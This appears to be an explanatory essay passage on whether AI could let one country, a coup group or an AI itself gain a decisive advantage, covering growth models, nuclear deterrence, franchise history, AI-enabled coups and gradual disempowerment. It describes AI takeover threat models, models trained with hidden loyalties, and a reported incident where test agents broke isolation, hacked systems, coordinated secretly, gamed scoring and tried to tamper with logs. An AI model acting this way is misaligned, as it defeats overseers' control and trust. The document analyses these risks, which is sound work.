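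They also disagreed about how much bargaining power existing companies would have. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with its rival. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, lure away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that this would be quick enough, because ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output, and it keeps important knowledge in people's heads and on computers that aren't connected to the internet.

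Davidson had argued that the new robots would be in places like Germany. Kokotajlo replied that European colonizers built mines, plantations and railways on African, American and Indian soil. Much of this happened through trade, and it did not make the people who lived there the equals of the Europeans. Davidson called the comparison chilling but still thought a German government could tax what foreigners produced there and use the money to buy AI. Kokotajlo thought the leader would keep its best AI for itself and refuse to sell anything that would help a competitor.

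Whether one leader could outgrow everyone else depends on force. Germany can tax an American-owned factory because it controls the land the factory stands on, whereas most colonized peoples did not control their land. This protection would last only while the leader was unable or unwilling to override the German government.

Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader could sabotage its rivals. A leader that expected a rival to match its AI in six months would have a strong motive to delay that rival, and could use superintelligent AI to plan how. Kokotajlo thought an American company might do this to its American competitors too. It could persuade the government to merge everyone's compute into one project to beat China, and arrange for its own managers or AI to run the project. How likely this is depends on how good AI becomes at persuasion and strategy, and neither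 of them could say much about that.

But a leader that sabotages its rivals is no longer growing peacefully within international norms, which is what made Davidson's route different from conquest. Its victims might respond with force, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote to Davidson that the essay had left out nuclear deterrence. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson agreed this was an oversight.

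Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, set out the argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating one in return. The outcome of a dispute then depends less on wealth than on which side cares more and will accept a greater risk of war. A much richer state can still apply pressure, but it can't safely threaten the other state's territory or its government's survival.

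An attacker could try to remove this protection by destroying all of the other side's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by building missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. AI might help with each, for example by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines. But submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and the defender can use decoys and false signals. British submarines also carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so a president would have to risk losing whole cities by relying on a system that had never been used.

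Specialists disagree about whether the attacker needs complete success. Many academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty, so even partial success is worth having.

Readers of Davidson's essay replied that a country which had outgrown the world would also have far better technology, and could eventually remove its rivals' ability to launch a second strike. One added that, after decades of such growth, much of its industry might be in space and out of reach. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could undo the nuclear balance. Winter-Levy accepts that fast progress could leave a state vulnerable for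 a time. He thinks the danger is greatest when AI improves the analysis of intelligence a state already collects, because other states would not see the change. Rivals would notice millions of underwater sensors or a huge new missile defence system, and would have time to respond.

In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib conclude that the winner of a race to AGI will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds. If deterrence fails, they argue, everyone is in danger no matter who wins, because states that fear losing their deterrent will take great risks to keep it.

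Deterrence seems a strong objection to the claim that economic size alone gives a decisive strategic advantage, but a weaker one to the claim that one country could outgrow the rest. A nuclear threat is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but growth never suddenly puts survival in question. Russia could hardly threaten nuclear war over another doubling of American output, and by the time the gap endangered its deterrent, it might be too late to act. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and many of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. Those unprotected states would be as exposed to a much richer leader as China was to Britain in 1839.

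### Whether growth has ever worked this way

In Davidson's equation, the growth rate is proportional to output. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that world population had followed roughly this pattern for most of history, because more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Many who expect AI to cause explosive growth cite the pattern as evidence, because it would make the last such acceleration part of a trend.

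In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel found very little support for the idea that it does. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a single transition explained the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. The older data are very poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

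David Roodman, who had fitted a model of this kind to the history of world output, replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Roodman writes the growth rate as

g = s × yᴮ,

where y is output and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to output, as in Davidson's equation and Kremer's hypothesis. Any value above 0 still gives growth that accelerates without limit, and Roodman's estimate was about 0.55.

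A lower B makes it harder for a leader to outgrow anyone. With B = 1, the leader in the example above grows 50-fold to become 51 times the follower's size. With B = 0.55, it has to grow about 165-fold to reach the same ratio, which gives the follower more time to copy and makes it more likely that some physical limit will stop the leader first.

Roodman also conceded part of Garfinkel's case. His model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10 percent chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820, so growth may come in separate bursts. He did not find this reassuring, because another burst could follow. In 2000, Hanson had treated history as a series of such bursts and projected that the economy might double in days or weeks during the next one.

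Christiano agreed that the ancient data were too unreliable to show acceleration. If estimates of the world's population in AD 1 are off by a factor of 1.5, the apparent speed-up over the following centuries could disappear. But he thought growth had plainly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that a continuous trend was a simpler explanation than several unconnected jumps. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth and says he is far from confident.

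Davidson's argument is about an economy that can manufacture its own workers, which no earlier economy could do, so it does not depend on the ancient data. But even if Davidson's equation fit world output perfectly, that would not show that the largest country grows fastest. China had the largest economy in 1820, and its share of world output fell by almost three quarters over the next century. Discoveries crossed borders, so a small country could benefit from ideas from all over the world. The equation fits separate countries only if the leader can keep its discoveries at home.

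## From machines that needed workers to agents that act

The leading country Davidson describes can outgrow the rest because AI and robots do all of its work. Industrial machines never replaced workers so completely. A mill full of power looms still needed people to mend broken threads, stoke the boiler and repair the machines. A government that wanted to use railways and rifles against its own people needed drivers and soldiers who would obey. These people could strike, desert or refuse. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, mutinied after officers ordered them to fire on demonstrators, and the Tsar abdicated three days later.

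*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their citizens fairly well largely because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and Kulveit and colleagues think this makes them freer to ignore the public. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes.

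Being needed did not always protect workers. Planters in the American South depended on the labor of enslaved people and controlled them by force. Workers gained power from being needed mainly where they could organize and where soldiers were reluctant to shoot them.

### The threat behind the vote

Britain gave more men the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although existing voters could expect the new ones to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains these reforms as a way to avoid revolution. The rich can offer rioters a share of their wealth, but everyone knows the rich may stop sharing once the unrest ends. Giving poor people the vote makes the offer believable, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

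Acemoglu and Robinson model this as a game in which the poor are able to revolt in some years but not in others. Suppose the rich keep power but share as much as they can whenever a revolt is possible. In a year of unrest, that offer is worth as much to a poor family as a steady yearly income of

w + T × (1 − β(1 − q)),

where w is the family's ordinary income, T is the most the rich can transfer to it in a year, q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any later year, and β is the value the family puts on next year's income compared with this year's. In a democracy the family gets w + T every year.

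For example, let w be 100, T be 40 and β be 0.9, and suppose a revolution would leave the family with 120 a year, because the fighting destroys much of what the poor hope to take. If a revolt is possible in one year out of five, the offer is worth only 111, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote, which is worth 140. If a revolt is possible in three years out of five, the offer is worth 126 and the rich can keep power. A well-organized working class is therefore less likely to win the vote, because it can enforce promises without voting. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got real democracy.

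The British evidence fits the theory reasonably well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution, and found strong support for the theory.

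A rival explanation is competition between political parties. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb argued that Benjamin Disraeli, who steered the 1867 Act through the House of Commons, hoped the new voters would reward his Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the Conservatives lost the next election. The Act also enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong. They admit that the loss doesn't prove Disraeli expected it. They also accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote, a reform that did not threaten to redistribute much wealth.

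If machines that never refused an order replaced soldiers and police, a revolution would have no chance of success, and in this model the rich would offer no concessions. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that excluding people is hard once they have the vote and have formed parties, but a ruler with AI workers and AI police could do it more easily. If values and party competition also helped to extend the vote, democracy has some support besides fear of revolution and might survive for a while without that fear.

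### Coups without human helpers

Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs many people to cooperate. When a group of senior Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, do without such helpers. A head of state could have AI systems for the army and civil service built to obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Somebody at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys, and that model might pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build. The leaders of an AI project could keep exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and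 designing weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* connects the danger with industrial history, arguing that countries that needed educated citizens to use new technology had a reason to be democratic, and that AI could reverse this.

A coup does not by itself produce a decisive actor. The new rulers of a middle-sized country would still face every other country's army. But a group that took over the United States would inherit its hold on AI chips as well as its armed forces. So the presence of several companies with good AI in the leading country doesn't rule out a decisive actor, because a single group could gain control of all of them by taking over the government.

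Armies still consist mostly of people and buy new equipment slowly. Coup plotters who wanted to replace soldiers with robots would have to do much of it in public, over several years, while officers, judges and legislators could object. Their opponents would have AI too. These are good reasons to doubt that such a coup could happen soon in a well-established democracy, but governments in an arms race might automate their forces much faster than they buy ships and aircraft now.

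Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. These measures would make it harder for one group to control everything it needed.

People who used AI to stage a coup might not keep power for long. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that the coup's leaders would make it very easy for an AI with its own aims to take over, because they would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it.

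### Cortés, Pizarro and the AI that starts small

AI systems could become the decisive actor without any humans plotting it. Steam engines had no aims, so counting their owners gave a fair idea of how widely industrial power was spread. The same count could be misleading for AI, because ten companies might run millions of agents whose aims differ from those of all ten. Those agents might cooperate across company lines, or one AI might act alone.

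Many people doubt this because an AI would start in a laboratory with little money and no weapons, and would apparently have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo answers with three conquests from the early sixteenth century. He says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but he thinks they show how much a small force can do.

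Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people. For his final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor that he came in peace, and took him hostage at their meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. In several battles, his opponents had more cannon.

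Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish and Portuguese had experience from earlier conquests, whereas their opponents had never met anyone like them. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process, in which a conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one. An AI could do the same by advising one group of people against another until it was the real ruler. He adds that the AIs would not have to be united. Cortés defeated a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards, yet Spain ended up with both empires.

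Historians have objected to the picture of a few Europeans defeating whole empires. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that the Spanish relied on many thousands of native and black fighters, who vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary. City-states that resented Aztec rule did most of the fighting, for their own reasons. For years afterwards, the Spanish governed largely through local nobles and collected tribute much as the Aztecs had.

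Other writers, including Jared Diamond in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), give disease a larger role. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his sons had fought a war over the succession. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital but before he conquered it. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds if it had killed nine tenths of their opponents. But a society that loses nine tenths of its people probably loses much more than nine tenths of its strength, because the survivors have no commanders and no harvest. Albuquerque is also a weaker precedent because he took ports and left the large inland empires alone.

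These objections refute the idea that 500 men were strong enough to conquer Mexico by themselves, but Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Cortés succeeded because thousands of people thought he would be useful against their enemies, and an AI could probably find governments and companies that thought the same about it. The leaders of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important allies, made a bargain that was reasonable at the time, though the Spanish later broke the treaties.

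Two differences weaken the analogy. The Aztecs did not know about Spain and could not prepare for an invasion, whereas governments have had years of warnings about AI. Cortés could also feed his army on local maize, but an AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, which people could cut off until robots can supply them. The successful conquerors are also a biased sample. Kokotajlo estimates that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and says that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too.

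### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round its controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test.

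Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. The three investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that the hack involved about 1,200 agents in separate test environments. Within four hours, agents had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

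Nobody had asked the agents to organize themselves or attack another company. This is the clearest difference from industrial machinery, which could injure people or break down but never made plans with other machines. It also shows that AI agents can coordinate even when they are kept separate. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on.

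The incident does not show that AI agents could take control of a country, or even keep control of a company. The agents involved were trying to get a good score on a test, and a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". To seize power, they would have needed to keep their computers running after people tried to switch them off, get resources that nobody could take back, and defeat or win over governments. A successful hack might help with some of this, but only with a small part.

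OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but less so about a company's internal research, where its newest models run first and sometimes with fewer restrictions.

Outsiders still know only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader complained that the company had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent inquiry. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US government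 transport accident investigators get.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. This may well be right, and it doesn't require the agents to have wanted power. But control over computers and people is useful for many tasks, so a more capable agent could become dangerous just by trying to complete its task.

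### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which no person or AI seizes power. Companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do, and later let it make investment and hiring decisions because it is faster than their managers. Governments automate their offices and armies to keep up with other governments. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but people end up with little influence over the economy or the state.

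Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages make up about 60 percent of American national output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Companies therefore need people both to produce goods and to buy them. The share going to wages has stayed roughly the same for over a century, despite electricity and computers, because machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. The researchers think AI is different because it could do the new tasks as well. Industrial history contains one example of such complete replacement. Britain had over three million working horses in 1901, but engines could eventually do nearly all their work, and by the 1920s the number of horses had fallen sharply.

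People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people direct 90 percent of all spending and AI systems direct 10 percent. If human spending grows by 2 percent a year and AI spending by 30 percent, after 20 years people direct almost 50 percent more spending than before, but less than 7 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford to live.

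They think the process would be hard to stop because each part of society affects the others. Voters might ask the government to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and influencing public opinion. A government that got most of its taxes from those companies would have less reason to listen to the voters. Making each AI system do what its designer intended would not solve the problem, since the designers are under the same competitive pressure as everyone else.

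Christiano described something similar in a 2019 post called "What failure looks like". He worried that AI would be much better at pursuing easily measured goals than the things people care about. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes without making anyone safer, and an investor might get richer on paper while losing control of how the money was used. People would gradually lose the ability to correct this. In the second half of the post, AI systems that seek influence become part of so many institutions that a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures after which people never regain control.

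Gradual disempowerment fits the industrial pattern better than a coup or an AI takeover, because no company or state gains a decisive strategic advantage. Yet Kulveit and colleagues think it could permanently disempower humanity and perhaps lead to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Because there would be no conspirators to stop, much of the work of prevention would be managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

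The argument has weak points. AI systems generally can't own property today, so the profits from their work go to shareholders, pension funds and governments, which can spend them on people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would do too much, too quickly, for the owners to supervise. That might give owners less control, but they wouldn't necessarily stop receiving the income or wanting things for themselves. Well-behaved AI advisers might also help people notice what was happening and agree on what to do about it.

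The claim about competition is also stronger than history supports. Countries have limited working hours, banned child labour and paid for pensions without losing out to harsher rivals. But healthy and educated workers helped those countries compete, and that benefit would disappear if people were no longer useful as workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is doubtful if AI developers still depend on society working normally. Mass unemployment could reduce the sales that pay for new data centres, and strikes or riots could close the ports and factories that supply them. Such disruption would hurt people too, but it could give them a chance to bargain while AI companies still needed them.

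That chance might be brief. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people and institutions won't speed up along with technology. They write that going through a century of technological change in ten years would be like living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. British workers had 35 years between the first widening of the vote and the second, which would shrink to three and a half years at ten times the pace.
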